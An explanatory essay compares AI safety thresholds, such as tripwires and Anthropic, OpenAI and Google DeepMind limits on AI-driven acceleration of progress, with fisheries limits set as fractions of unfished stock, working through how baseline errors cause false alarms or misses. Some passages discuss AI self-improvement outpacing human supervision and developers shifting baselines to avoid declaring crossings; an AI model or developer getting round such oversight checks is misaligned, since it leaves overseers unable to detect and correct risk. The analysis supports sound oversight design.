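# Setting AI capability thresholds when the baseline is uncertain

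## Thresholds measured against a baseline

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer or regulator chooses in advance and ties to an action, such as tighter security, a restricted release or a halt to training. Most of these thresholds describe something a model can do. Some instead compare a quantity with its own earlier value, as when a company promises to act once AI progress runs at twice its past pace. That earlier value, the baseline, can't be measured directly. Someone has to estimate it from whatever records exist, and an error in the estimate also moves the threshold. Fisheries managers have the same difficulty. *Reference Points*, a guide from the Pacific Community (SPC), uses the adult biomass of a stock relative to what it would be without fishing as its example of a limit.

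The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the AI developers' industry body, gives two reasons for choosing a threshold before development starts. Safeguards against severe harms can take a long time to build, and safety decisions tend to become ad hoc without a threshold agreed beforehand. Developers could set the threshold at an amount of training compute, which is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger. They could also set it at an estimated probability and severity of harm, which is closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate these reliably for frontier AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, and the kind companies' safety frameworks use most.

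### Tripwires and if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023 with the evaluation group METR, calls the capability that sets off such an action a tripwire. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the promise a general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, and he discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

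His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The tripwire is a model whose advice could give a malicious novice a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model can give such advice, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice probably means pausing when the warning signs appear.

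The hard step is finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, novices with a laboratory and the model would try to build the weapon, and their results would be compared with those of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that fails these would also fail the real task. These tests can underestimate a model's ability if better prompting or extra tools would bring out more of it, or overestimate it if the model has only memorised similar problems.

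Part of the appeal is political. People who expect the dangerous capability next year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, since the second group expects the commitment to require little beyond testing.

Which capabilities deserve a tripwire? Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria:

- A plausible threat model connects the capability to harm, beyond the risks that society already faces.
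- Cutting the risk to a low level could take mitigations that are difficult or slow to build. Where a cheap fix exists, a developer can simply apply it.
- Without those mitigations the potential damage is very high. His rough marks are a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of "limit evals", his name for the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so.
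- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The fourth criterion matters most for what follows. If nobody knows how to test for a tripwire, whoever has the results decides what they mean, and that is usually the company that would face the consequences if the tripwire were crossed.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published framework of this kind, with a version that no longer implies a pause when the company cannot keep risks acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company's main reason was that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. The company also said that the old policy had rewarded it for not declaring a threshold crossed, because a declaration would bring very costly mitigations or even a pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*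 that one original goal was to create "forcing functions" for developers to work urgently on mitigations, which did not require ironclad commitments. Critics in the discussion of that post objected that a company has committed to nothing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that his writing on the subject had always looked to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses. The critics have a point about the word "commitment", but even a rule whose only penalty is embarrassment needs outsiders to be able to tell when a threshold has been crossed.

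### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is defined by a task a model can do, and a relative threshold by a share or multiple of a baseline. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research and development includes both. A model crosses it if it can do all the tasks of the major capability research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost. AI also crosses it if it leads, "by any mechanism", to a dramatic acceleration in capabilities over the pace of 2022–2024. Anthropic moved from an absolute threshold to a relative one in its 2026 policy, which replaced a test about automating an entry-level researcher with one about compressing past progress into less time.

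The main argument for relative thresholds is that they still work when the measure changes. Once the best models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer register improvement, and researchers switch to a harder one whose points mean something else. A threshold set in points on the old benchmark is then useless. A ratio between two rates of improvement has no units, so it stays the same if a new index multiplies every score by the same factor or adds the same constant to all of them. However, both periods must be placed on one scale, and an index that stretches the top of the range more than the bottom will change the ratio even though the models' actual progress has not changed.

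Relative thresholds can also catch effects that arise in ways nobody foresaw. Karnofsky notes that AI models might speed up research through different, complementary abilities even if they never match human researchers skill for skill. A measure of overall progress might detect that speedup, which a checklist of human tasks would miss.

The case for absolute thresholds is that they don't require historical data. A developer can test a single model against a single description before release. A change in the pace of progress can be measured only after enough progress has accumulated, and by then the acceleration is already under way.

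In practice the two kinds of threshold overlap. Karnofsky's tripwire for advanced weapons programmes refers to what a well-resourced team of top experts could do as of 2023, and the novice experiment above means little without its control group, so both use a baseline of a sort. Researchers who doubt a control group can recruit another. But a relative threshold on the pace of progress depends on what happened in 2022–2024, which researchers can only re-estimate from existing observations.

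### What a wrong baseline does

Write B for the baseline, k for the threshold ratio and T for the threshold itself. Then

T = kB.

With X for the current level, the measured ratio is

R = X/B,

and the rule fires when R reaches k, which is the same as X reaching T. In this form the ratio k looks like the whole rule. It is only half of it, since two people who agree on k = 2 and disagree about B have agreed on nothing that either could check.

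Suppose a developer promises to act when the pace of progress on some capability index reaches double its baseline. The true baseline is 10 points a year, so the true threshold is 20. The current pace is 18, or 1.8 times the baseline, so the developer should not act. But if its analysts estimate the baseline at 8, the threshold drops to 16, the measured ratio rises to 2.25, and the developer acts. This is a false alarm, which means acting when the true pace has not passed the true threshold. The opposite error is a miss, which means failing to act when it has. If the true pace were 22 and the analysts estimated the baseline at 12, they would measure a ratio of 1.83 and the developer would not act, although the pace had more than doubled.

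| Baseline used | Threshold (k = 2) | Measured ratio, pace of 18 | Measured ratio, pace of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 2.25 (false alarm) | 2.75 |
| 9 | 18 | 2.00 (false alarm) | 2.44 |
| 10 (true value) | 20 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 12 | 24 | 1.50 | 1.83 (miss) |

In general, the measured ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the true baseline and divided by the estimated one. An estimate 20% too low therefore inflates the ratio by 25%, while one 20% too high shrinks it by only about 17%. Near the threshold, even a small error can cause a false alarm, and at a pace of 18, a baseline estimate 10% too low is enough. These figures assume that the analysts know the current pace exactly, which they will not.

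Underestimating the baseline can give an AI developer a false alarm, but it has the opposite effect for a fish stock, where the danger lies below the threshold. Managers who underestimate the stock's unfished size will overestimate the fraction that remains, so they can fail to notice that the stock has fallen below the threshold.

Errors in the baseline can also be convenient for the developer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an incentive not to declare crossings, and a developer could act on it by raising a baseline that is still open to argument. Raising B from 10 to 12 means a crossing no longer counts as one, even though the promised multiple hasn't changed. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to define and agree on capability thresholds while they design a test, rather than debate them once results are in. For a relative threshold, that agreement has to include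 the baseline's value, the years it comes from and the method behind it. Experts seem to want something similar for thresholds generally. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists in autumn 2024 and found broad agreement that thresholds should be justified, open to outside verification, and set with uncertainties in mind. Respondents also saw conflicts of interest as a challenge, but they did not agree on how to justify any specific threshold. The questionnaire never asked outright whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so its framing may explain some of the agreement.

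### Limit, trigger and buffer

The rule described so far starts action exactly at the limit it is meant to protect, which few people who manage a serious hazard would choose. The limit is the true level that should not be passed, the trigger is the measured value at which action starts, and the buffer is the distance between them. Fisheries bodies have distinguished limits from triggers for years, under varying names. WWF (2012) compares the limit to a red traffic light and the trigger to a yellow one. GFCM (2014), the fisheries commission for the Mediterranean, calls the trigger a "threshold reference point" and says its purpose is to lower the probability that a fishery passes the limit.

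AI developers have a version of this. Karnofsky suggests that a commitment take effect when tests show a model is near the tripwire, before the capability is clearly present. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires additional safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" its Critical level, so a forecast can trigger them.

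*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), which its author calls a rough research note, sets a warning sign below the danger line to leave a buffer. Both are measured against the pace of software progress in 2020–23, meaning improvement from better algorithms and data rather than more computing power. The danger line is AI that makes this progress three times as fast, and the warning sign is twice as fast. A developer would watch for three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within 18 months. For example, if the compute needed to train a given capability halved every year in 2020–23, the warning sign would be an eightfold fall in 18 months. Davidson chose the long window so that a few lucky months would be less likely to trigger the rule. If the speed-up is plausibly due to AI, he says the developer should pause unless it already has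 strong protective measures.

Setting the trigger below the limit leaves room for considerable error in the baseline. When the true ratio has reached 3, a developer with its trigger at 2 will miss the crossing only if it has overestimated the baseline by more than half. With the trigger at 3, any overestimate would cause a miss. The buffer also produces more false alarms, some of them by design, since a developer that pauses at a true ratio of 2.1 has acted before reaching the limit. For fisheries, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reference Points & Rules* recommends a wider buffer between target and limit where uncertainty is greater. The same logic applies to a trigger, but a wide buffer around a poorly known baseline can repeatedly halt useful work without need, and a company that has stopped twice for this reason will be tempted to rewrite the rule.

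A buffer also provides time only if the level rises through it slowly. Davidson concedes that a sudden acceleration could take the speed-up from twofold to threefold before anyone had measured the twofold level. He proposes using an absolute test alongside the relative one. For example, a developer might give a model ten AI research tasks. If the model could not do five of them unaided, the developer could argue that a large acceleration was implausible. The developer would not need to know the past pace of progress to tell whether the model can do a task, but would still have to judge how many tasks would add up to a threefold speed-up.

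Anyone who adopts a relative threshold therefore has to judge how good the baseline estimate is, decide how early to set the trigger given the quality of that estimate, and decide when a crossing or a doubt about the baseline should prompt a review.

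## Fisheries limits set as fractions of the unfished stock

Fisheries scientists call their baseline B0, or unfished biomass. It is the weight of spawning fish that a stock would have if nobody fished it. Governments set many fishing limits as fractions of B0, and 20% is a common choice. Yet scientists have rarely measured B0, because the boats usually arrived well before the surveys did. Methot, Karp and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination*, distinguish a "virgin" stock, meaning its actual condition before fishing began, from an "unfished" one, which can be purely theoretical. Fishing rules usually rely on the theoretical kind. (Some scientists let it vary over time and call the result dynamic B0.)

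Orange roughy, a deep-water fish that New Zealand boats catch on the Chatham Rise, shows how little data there may be for estimating an unfished stock. It can live for 120 to 150 years and matures at about 25 to 35. Commercial fishing began in 1979, only about one generation of fish ago, and the acoustic surveys that scientists now use to track the largest stock start in 2002.

### Reconstructing B0 from catches and surveys

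The basic method is bookkeeping. A stock loses fish to boats and to natural deaths, and gains weight as fish grow and young ones join. If surplus production means the gains minus the natural deaths, then

current biomass = B0 − total catch + total surplus production.

Suppose boats have taken 200,000 tonnes and a survey finds 50,000 tonnes left. If the stock produced no surplus in that time, B0 was 250,000 tonnes and 20% of it remains. If the stock replaced 60,000 tonnes of what the boats took, B0 was only 190,000 tonnes and 26% remains. Both estimates use the same catch records and survey, but they differ in the stock's assumed productivity over decades when nobody was measuring it.

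In practice scientists do this sum separately for each age of fish. Dunn, Datta and Doonan (2025), in *Stock assessment of Chatham Rise orange roughy in 2025*, did so for the stock on the east and south of the Rise. Their model begins with an unfished population, which a constant number of one-year-olds, R0, joins every year. Scientists call this inflow recruitment. If natural mortality is M, the number of fish alive at age a is

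N(a) = R0 × e^(−M(a − 1)),

and B0 is the combined weight of the mature ones. In one run R0 is 39.5 million fish and M is 0.045, so about 4.4% of the fish die of natural causes each year. Half of them are mature by about age 28 or 29, which leaves roughly 250 million adults. The run's B0 of 349,000 tonnes then implies an average weight of about 1.4 kg.

The model then moves forward year by year, subtracting each year's catch. Even the catch history requires some assumptions. The team divided the reported catch among the fishing grounds and raised it by an assumed percentage to account for unreported catch.

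The model then compares the predicted population with the surveys, in which ships send sound through spawning aggregations and scientists estimate the tonnage of fish from the echoes. A survey misses some of the fish, so the team assumed that recent ones covered about 80% of the spawning stock, with some allowance for error. The software searches for the values of R0 and the other unknowns that best reproduce the survey results, and B0 is then calculated from R0.

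The estimate of B0 also depends on how the number of young fish changes with the number of spawners. Scientists measure this with steepness, the share of unfished recruitment that remains when the spawning stock has fallen to 20% of B0. At a steepness of 1, the depleted stock produces as many young as the unfished stock did, while at 0.3 it produces less than a third as many. A stock with high steepness replaces more of the fish that are caught, so the same catches and surveys imply a smaller B0. Burch, Dorn and Martell (2026), in *2026 Independent International Review of Orange Roughy Stock Assessment Modelling*, cite an earlier estimate of about 0.6 for orange roughy, with a credible interval from 0.31 to 0.95, which rules out little. Dunn and colleagues assumed no link between spawners and recruitment, but allowed recruitment to change once, in 1980. Their model estimated later recruitment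 at 14–40% of the earlier level.

The team presented four versions of the result, running the model with each of two echosounder frequencies, both with and without fish age samples. The two frequencies, 38 and 120 kHz, had given similar estimates for years and then diverged for reasons nobody could establish.

| Data in the model | B0 (tonnes) | 2025 biomass (tonnes) | Share of B0 | Chance below 20% | Chance below 10% |
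|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 kHz | 349,000 | 52,000 | 16% | 94% | 1% |
| 120 kHz | 369,000 | 29,000 | 8% | 100% | 91% |
| 38 kHz and ages | 442,000 | 82,000 | 18% | 72% | under 1% |
| 120 kHz and ages | 424,000 | 54,000 | 13% | 99% | 14% |

(The biomasses and shares are medians, so dividing one column by another does not give exactly the share shown.)

B0 differs by about a quarter between the lowest and highest runs, but current biomass differs almost threefold, so the baseline seems to be the better-known half of the ratio in this case. In a separate test, the team changed the assumed survey coverage by a fifth in either direction, which moved B0 by about 3% at most but current biomass by 15–24%. The likely reason is that the boats caught so much fish that the unfished stock must have been large, whatever the latest survey finds.

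That apparent precision depends on M, however, which the team fixed at 0.045. Fisheries New Zealand, the government's fisheries agency, commissioned a panel to review the science, and that panel, Burch and colleagues, derived a value of about 0.036 from the species' maximum age. At that rate the same recruitment would support about 60% more adults. B0 need not rise by as much, because the model would estimate a lower R0 to compensate. The catch and survey records aren't enough to determine M or B0, because a large stock with low mortality could have produced much the same records as a smaller one with higher mortality. When Dunn and colleagues estimated M along with the model's other parameters, the results were unstable.

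More data helped less than one might hope. At one spawning ground, old fish made up a substantial part of the sample in 1984, were absent in 2003 and reappeared in 2012. The age structure of such a long-lived population cannot change that way, so the samples must have been unrepresentative. The review panel concluded that no plausible combination of mortality, survey coverage and starting size could fully reconcile the survey trends with the recorded catches. Either the surveys do not measure what scientists think they do, or the model lacks some important process. In both cases, the uncertainty in B0 is wider than the spread of the four runs.

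The previous assessment, in 2020, put the same stock within its target range of 30–50% of B0. Scientists rejected that assessment in 2023 because the surveys did not show the recovery it predicted, and in 2025 they estimated the stock at 8–18% of B0.

### The New Zealand standard

New Zealand's rules combine B0 with a second quantity, maximum sustainable yield (MSY), which is the largest average catch that a stock can support over the long term. A stock at its full unfished size has no surplus to harvest, since deaths cancel out growth and recruitment. A tiny stock has little surplus either, because it has few fish to grow and breed. The largest surplus lies in between. In the simplest model, surplus production at biomass B is

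rB(1 − B/B0),

where r is the stock's growth rate when it is very small. This expression peaks when B is half of B0. The biomass that gives the maximum yield is called BMSY, and in models with a more realistic link between spawners and young it often lies between 30% and 50% of B0.

The Ministry of Fisheries' *Harvest Strategy Standard for New Zealand Fisheries* (2008) sets three levels:

- The target is BMSY, an accepted substitute for it, or something more cautious. Managers should give the stock at least a 50% chance of achieving it.
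- The soft limit is half of BMSY or 20% of B0, whichever is higher. A stock below it needs a formal rebuilding plan with a deadline. The plan may take as long as the stock would need to reach its target without any fishing, or up to twice that.
- The hard limit is a quarter of BMSY or 10% of B0, again whichever is higher. Below this, the government should consider closing the fishery.

Managers must justify departing from these defaults. In the terms of the previous section, the soft limit works as a trigger ahead of the hard limit, and the standard describes the gap between them as a buffer.

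Since nobody can observe the true share of B0, the standard treats a limit as breached when the probability that the stock is below it exceeds 50%. A closed fishery may reopen only when there is at least a 70% probability that the stock is back above the soft limit, and a depleted stock counts as rebuilt only when there is a 70% probability that it has reached its target. The Ministry uses the higher figure to prevent managers from abandoning a rebuilding plan, or reopening a fishery, too soon.

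All four runs for orange roughy in 2025 put the chance of being below 20% well above half, so under the probability rule the stock had breached the soft limit. Only one run, with a 91% chance of being below 10%, showed a breach of the hard limit. The case for considering closure therefore depended on which echosounder to trust and whether to include the ages. According to Sealord (2025), a fishing company, Fisheries New Zealand offered three options: cutting the allowable catch by 35%, cutting it by 69%, or closing the fishery.

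Under a 50% rule, the width of the uncertainty range doesn't affect whether a stock has breached a limit. A stock whose median estimate is 21% of B0 has not breached the soft limit, whether the plausible range runs from 20% to 22% or from 5% to 40%. The Ministry of Fisheries applies caution when setting targets and limits, which it advises should be more conservative for poorly understood stocks, and when choosing fishing strategies. It asks scientists to test each strategy in simulation, where it should have no more than a 10% chance of taking the stock below the soft limit and no more than a 2% chance of taking it below the hard limit.

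New Zealand uses the soft limit as its main measure for reporting on its fisheries. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *How we assess fish stocks* lists 149 stocks whose status against that limit is known, and 130 of them (87%) are above it.

### The 40-10 rule

The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fisheries off the US west coast, uses B0 differently, in a harvest control rule called the 40-10 rule. A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that sets the permitted catch or fishing rate from the estimated state of a stock. As the Ministry of Fisheries describes it, the 40-10 rule allows fishing at a constant optimal rate while the stock is above 40% of B0 and reduces the rate linearly below that, reaching zero at 10% of B0.

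With D for the current biomass divided by B0, F for the permitted fishing rate and F* for the optimal one:

- F = F* if D is 0.40 or more;
- F = F* × (D − 0.10) / 0.30 if D is between 0.10 and 0.40;
- F = 0 if D is 0.10 or less.

Drawing the straight line in tonnes of catch instead gives a more lenient rule, though the two sound alike. Under the version above, a shrinking stock reduces the catch twice, because the boats take a smaller share of fewer fish. A line drawn in tonnes already includes the effect of having fewer fish.

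A stock of 30,000 tonnes is at 30% of B0 if B0 is 100,000 tonnes, and at 20% if B0 is 150,000 tonnes. If the optimal rate is 5% of the stock a year, a healthy stock of this size would allow an annual catch of 1,500 tonnes.

| | B0 = 100,000 tonnes | B0 = 150,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of B0 | 30% | 20% |
| New Zealand standard | Above the soft limit; ordinary measures to reach the target | Exactly on the soft limit |
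| 40-10, line in fishing rate | Two-thirds of the optimal rate: 1,000 tonnes | One-third of the optimal rate: 500 tonnes |
| 40-10, line in catch | 1,333 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

Under the New Zealand standard, the stock needs no formal rebuilding plan with the smaller B0, although managers must still increase it if its target is, say, 40% of B0. With the larger B0, 150,000 tonnes, the stock is at the 20% limit. If 20% is the median estimate, the probability of being below the limit is 50%, and a breach requires more than 50%, so the stock still needs no plan. It would need one if B0 were 151,000 tonnes. It would also need one at 150,000 tonnes if BMSY were 45% of B0, because the limit is the higher of 20% of B0 and half of BMSY, which would then be 22.5% of B0.

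The 40-10 rule has no such edge at 20%. When the rule lowers the fishing rate in a straight line, raising B0 from 150,000 to 151,000 tonnes cuts the permitted catch by about 7 tonnes, or 1.3%. But once the stock is below 40% of B0, any revision of B0 changes the catch, so crews may lose income because an analyst changed an assumption about mortality. A step is easier to plan around as long as the estimate stays well away from it, while a slope is less disruptive when the estimate is close to the threshold and isn't reliable to within a few per cent.

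### Where 20% came from

The main justification for the 20% limit is that a badly depleted stock may no longer produce enough young to replace itself. No experiment established the figure. Scientists looked for the stock size at which this failure starts to happen, and in an early source, *The Potential Yield of Fish Stocks* (1983), Beddington and Cooke took 20% of the unfished spawning stock as a level below which recruitment might be expected to decline.

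In *How Much Spawning per Recruit Is Enough?*, Mace and Sissenwine (1993) examined 91 European and North American populations to estimate what share of its unfished lifetime spawning an average young fish must still achieve for the population to replace itself. This share averaged about 19% but varied widely, and they advised using 30% for poorly known stocks. Myers, Rosenberg and colleagues (1994), in *In Search of Thresholds for Recruitment Overfishing*, tested several possible thresholds on 72 populations. They preferred the stock size at which average recruitment falls to half its maximum, which is a different fraction of B0 for each stock.

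This evidence supports a figure near 20% for an average stock, but Mace and Sissenwine's 19% is a share of spawning per young fish, not of total biomass. The Ministry of Fisheries' *Operational Guidelines for New Zealand’s Harvest Strategy Standard* (2007) warn that the two kinds of percentage are directly comparable only if recruitment does not depend on the size of the spawning stock, and whether it does is the question here.

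The 20% figure can also be derived from maximum sustainable yield. Following federal technical advice of 1998, many US fisheries adopted half of BMSY, the biomass that produces this yield, as the point at which a stock needs a rebuilding plan. If BMSY is about 40% of B0, a common default, half of it is 20% of B0. New Zealand scientists had also been using 20% since 1992, when a study of orange roughy assessed fishing strategies by their risk of taking the stock below that level, so the figure was already familiar by 2008.

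The Ministry's guidelines also give a reason for keeping limits well above the point of collapse. When fish are very scarce, they may fail to find mates or may lose more young to predators, which speeds up the decline. Even productive species such as sardine and herring have taken 30 to 40 years to recover from very low levels. These are good reasons for a margin, but they support a limit of 15% or 25% of the unfished stock equally well.

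Governments also disagreed about what should happen at 20%. In New Zealand a stock below that level needs a plan, whereas Australia decided in 2007 that targeted fishing of key stocks in its Commonwealth fisheries should stop below it. Federal fisheries off Alaska had a general hard limit of 5%, but the limit for one pollock stock was 20%. According to *Harvest Strategy Standard*, a Fisheries New Zealand document on the consultation, recreational and environmental groups wanted New Zealand's hard limit set at 20% or more and thought 10% was much too risky. The studies of recruitment can't resolve that disagreement, because it is partly about how much risk to accept and who should bear the cost.

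The 20% default is attractive largely because it is convenient. Managers can use it to act on a stock that nobody has specially studied, and they don't have to argue over the fraction each time a catch cut is due. Anyone who wants a lower figure has to produce the evidence for it.

### Productivity and the alternative to a fixed fraction

The same fraction may not suit every stock, because species differ in productivity. Unlike orange roughy, anchovies grow fast, breed young and can support heavy fishing at a small fraction of their unfished stock size. The Ministry of Fisheries guidelines therefore suggest a different default target for each level of productivity. Halving these targets gives each group's limit under a rule of half BMSY.

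| Productivity | Examples | Default BMSY, as a share of B0 | Half of BMSY |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sardine, anchovy | 20–35% | 10–17.5% |
| Medium | Cod, hake | 30–45% | 15–22.5% |
| Low | Many sharks | 35–50% | 17.5–25% |
| Very low | Orange roughy | Over 45% | Over 22.5% |

A flat 20% is therefore stricter than half of BMSY for anchovies and laxer for orange roughy. The "whichever is higher" clause partly fixes this, because a slow-growing stock gets a higher limit if scientists can show that its BMSY is high. For fast-growing stocks, the flat limit probably means some lost catch, though the standard allows a lower soft limit for highly variable species if rigorous analysis supports it. Despite the "whichever is higher" clause, orange roughy still had limits of 20% and 10% in the 2025 assessment. A soft limit of 22.5% would not have changed that year's conclusion, because all four runs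 were already below 20%, but it could have required a plan sooner.

Productivity is also an imperfect guide to which stocks can recover. The guidelines note that short-lived species rebound quickly, but their numbers vary more, and a few bad breeding years can leave them with hardly any adults. Some long-lived species, such as Atlantic redfish, depend on rare years of unusually successful breeding.

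The usual reason for using a common fraction of B0 instead of estimating BMSY for each stock is that the estimate is often worse than the default. To estimate BMSY, scientists need to know how recruitment responds as the spawning stock shrinks, which is what steepness describes. According to the guidelines, a 1994 modelling study by Pamela Mace found that BMSY as a share of B0 barely changed across a range of growth and natural mortality rates, but depended strongly on how quickly recruitment rises from very low stock sizes. Growth and mortality are relatively easy to study, but scientists can observe recruitment at very low stock sizes only if a stock has nearly collapsed while being monitored. For that reason, the guidelines say that a general default may be more credible where a stock's own estimate depends on unsupported assumptions about steepness.

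In February 2008, New Zealand's High Court held that one provision of the Fisheries Act could operate only with estimates of both current biomass and BMSY, the biomass that produces the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). This ruled out methods that officials had used since 1986 for stocks without such estimates, and the law had to change so that ministers could still set catches for them. In the United States, Methot and colleagues now similarly advise calculating the MSY quantities directly if the relationship between spawners and recruits can be estimated, and using a proxy otherwise.

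The 2026 review panel disagrees. Burch and colleagues argue that the precision of a figure such as "25% of B0" comes from the steepness assumption, not from observation. They would define reference points by BMSY and by FMSY, the fishing rate that gives the maximum yield, and keep B0 mainly for communication. The model would estimate MSY and FMSY first and derive B0 from them because, they argue, scientists have independent evidence about MSY and FMSY. Past catches give some indication of how much a stock can yield, and growth, maturity and natural mortality put FMSY for orange roughy at about 2–3% of the fishable stock a year.

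The panel calls the new form algebraically equivalent to the old one, so any new information about BMSY comes from the new assumptions. BMSY for this species could still be 30% to 50% of B0, depending on steepness, so the defence of the default is fairly strong for a limit on biomass.

The panel's argument is stronger for a limit on the fishing rate, because checking it requires an estimate of the current stock but not of B0. The catch limit at the time of the 2025 assessment was 2,755 tonnes a year, or between 3.4% and 9.4% of the spawning biomass estimated in the four runs, all of them above the panel's 2–3%. But Dunn and colleagues calculated a higher range of acceptable rates by assuming recruitment typical of the whole period since 1911, and recent fishing was acceptable under that assumption in three of the four runs. When they assumed recruitment typical of the years since 1980, the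 acceptable rate was far lower, below 1% in two of the runs. So managers who limit the fishing rate still have to decide how productive the stock is.

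## AI thresholds written as multiples of past progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that helps to build better AI, and each defines it as a multiple of a past rate of progress. Fisheries managers, by contrast, set their thresholds as a fraction of a reconstructed stock size.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote of AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling researchers' productivity. These can differ substantially. If half of past progress came from researchers' ideas and half from bigger computers, doubling researchers' output would raise the overall rate by only 50%. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it meant doubling the overall rate. Its notes on the next two versions, the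 later from May 2026, mention no further change to this threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers AI self-improvement alongside biological, chemical and cyber risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the higher of the framework's two levels, Critical, as capability that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm. A model can reach Critical for self-improvement in two ways, both quoted and criticised in the LessWrong post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is to be a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second, the lagging indicator, is to cause a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement and four weeks as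 an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

This wording dates from April 2025 and may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing the framework. By then, its models had approached or crossed thresholds in the framework, which largely dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

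Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a level for models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates the current version to 17 April 2026 and criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. An earlier version (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommended particularly high security for models that reach its AI-research levels. The company later extended its safety approach for these levels to large internal deployments, according to a passage reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering.

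| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold ratio | 2 | 5 | No number |
| Baseline years | 2018–2024 | 2024 | "Historical", no years |
| Unit of progress | Aggregate AI capabilities | Model generations, such as o1 to o3 | AI progress, no unit |
| Must AI cause the speed-up? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How long it must last | One year, read literally | "Several months" | No period |
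| What follows | No automatic pause, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | High security, and safety measures that also cover large internal deployments |

The requirement that AI cause the speed-up matters because progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments, nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited that jump to coding agents, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. A threshold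 that required only a doubling of speed, whatever the cause, would nearly have been met because of a new training method.

But a developer whose pace has doubled can attribute the speed-up to the extra chips or staff it added in the same months, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise. The requirement therefore prevents one kind of false alarm, but it also makes it easier for a developer to deny that it has crossed the threshold.

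### Why developers chose a pace

The main argument is that testers need weeks to find out what a new model can do, where its safeguards fail and whether the repairs work, and they have less time if the next model arrives sooner. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI fears AI that improves itself without enough safeguards could advance faster than people can understand or supervise.

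A burst of progress is harder to oversee when AI does the research. A better model speeds up work on its successor, which may then speed up work on the next one, so the time available for testing could keep shrinking. AI would also be doing more of the work that people are supposed to check.

Anthropic also had a practical reason to change its test. On 10 February 2026, under the old test, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the test, probably because measuring the pace of progress seemed to avoid arguments about what a junior researcher's work involves.

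Speed is only a proxy for what people worry about. Rapid progress among weak models may be harmless, and a developer can reach a dangerous capability slowly. Pachocki's principle compares the pace of AI with the pace of safety work, whereas all three thresholds compare the pace of AI with its own past. These comparisons agree only if safety work continues at its old speed, which it may not. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers of existing staff.

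### Earlier triggers based on effective compute

Developers used multiples before 2026, mostly to decide when to test. They measured progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. A method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power doubles effective compute even if the amount of computing power stays the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the multiple at four.

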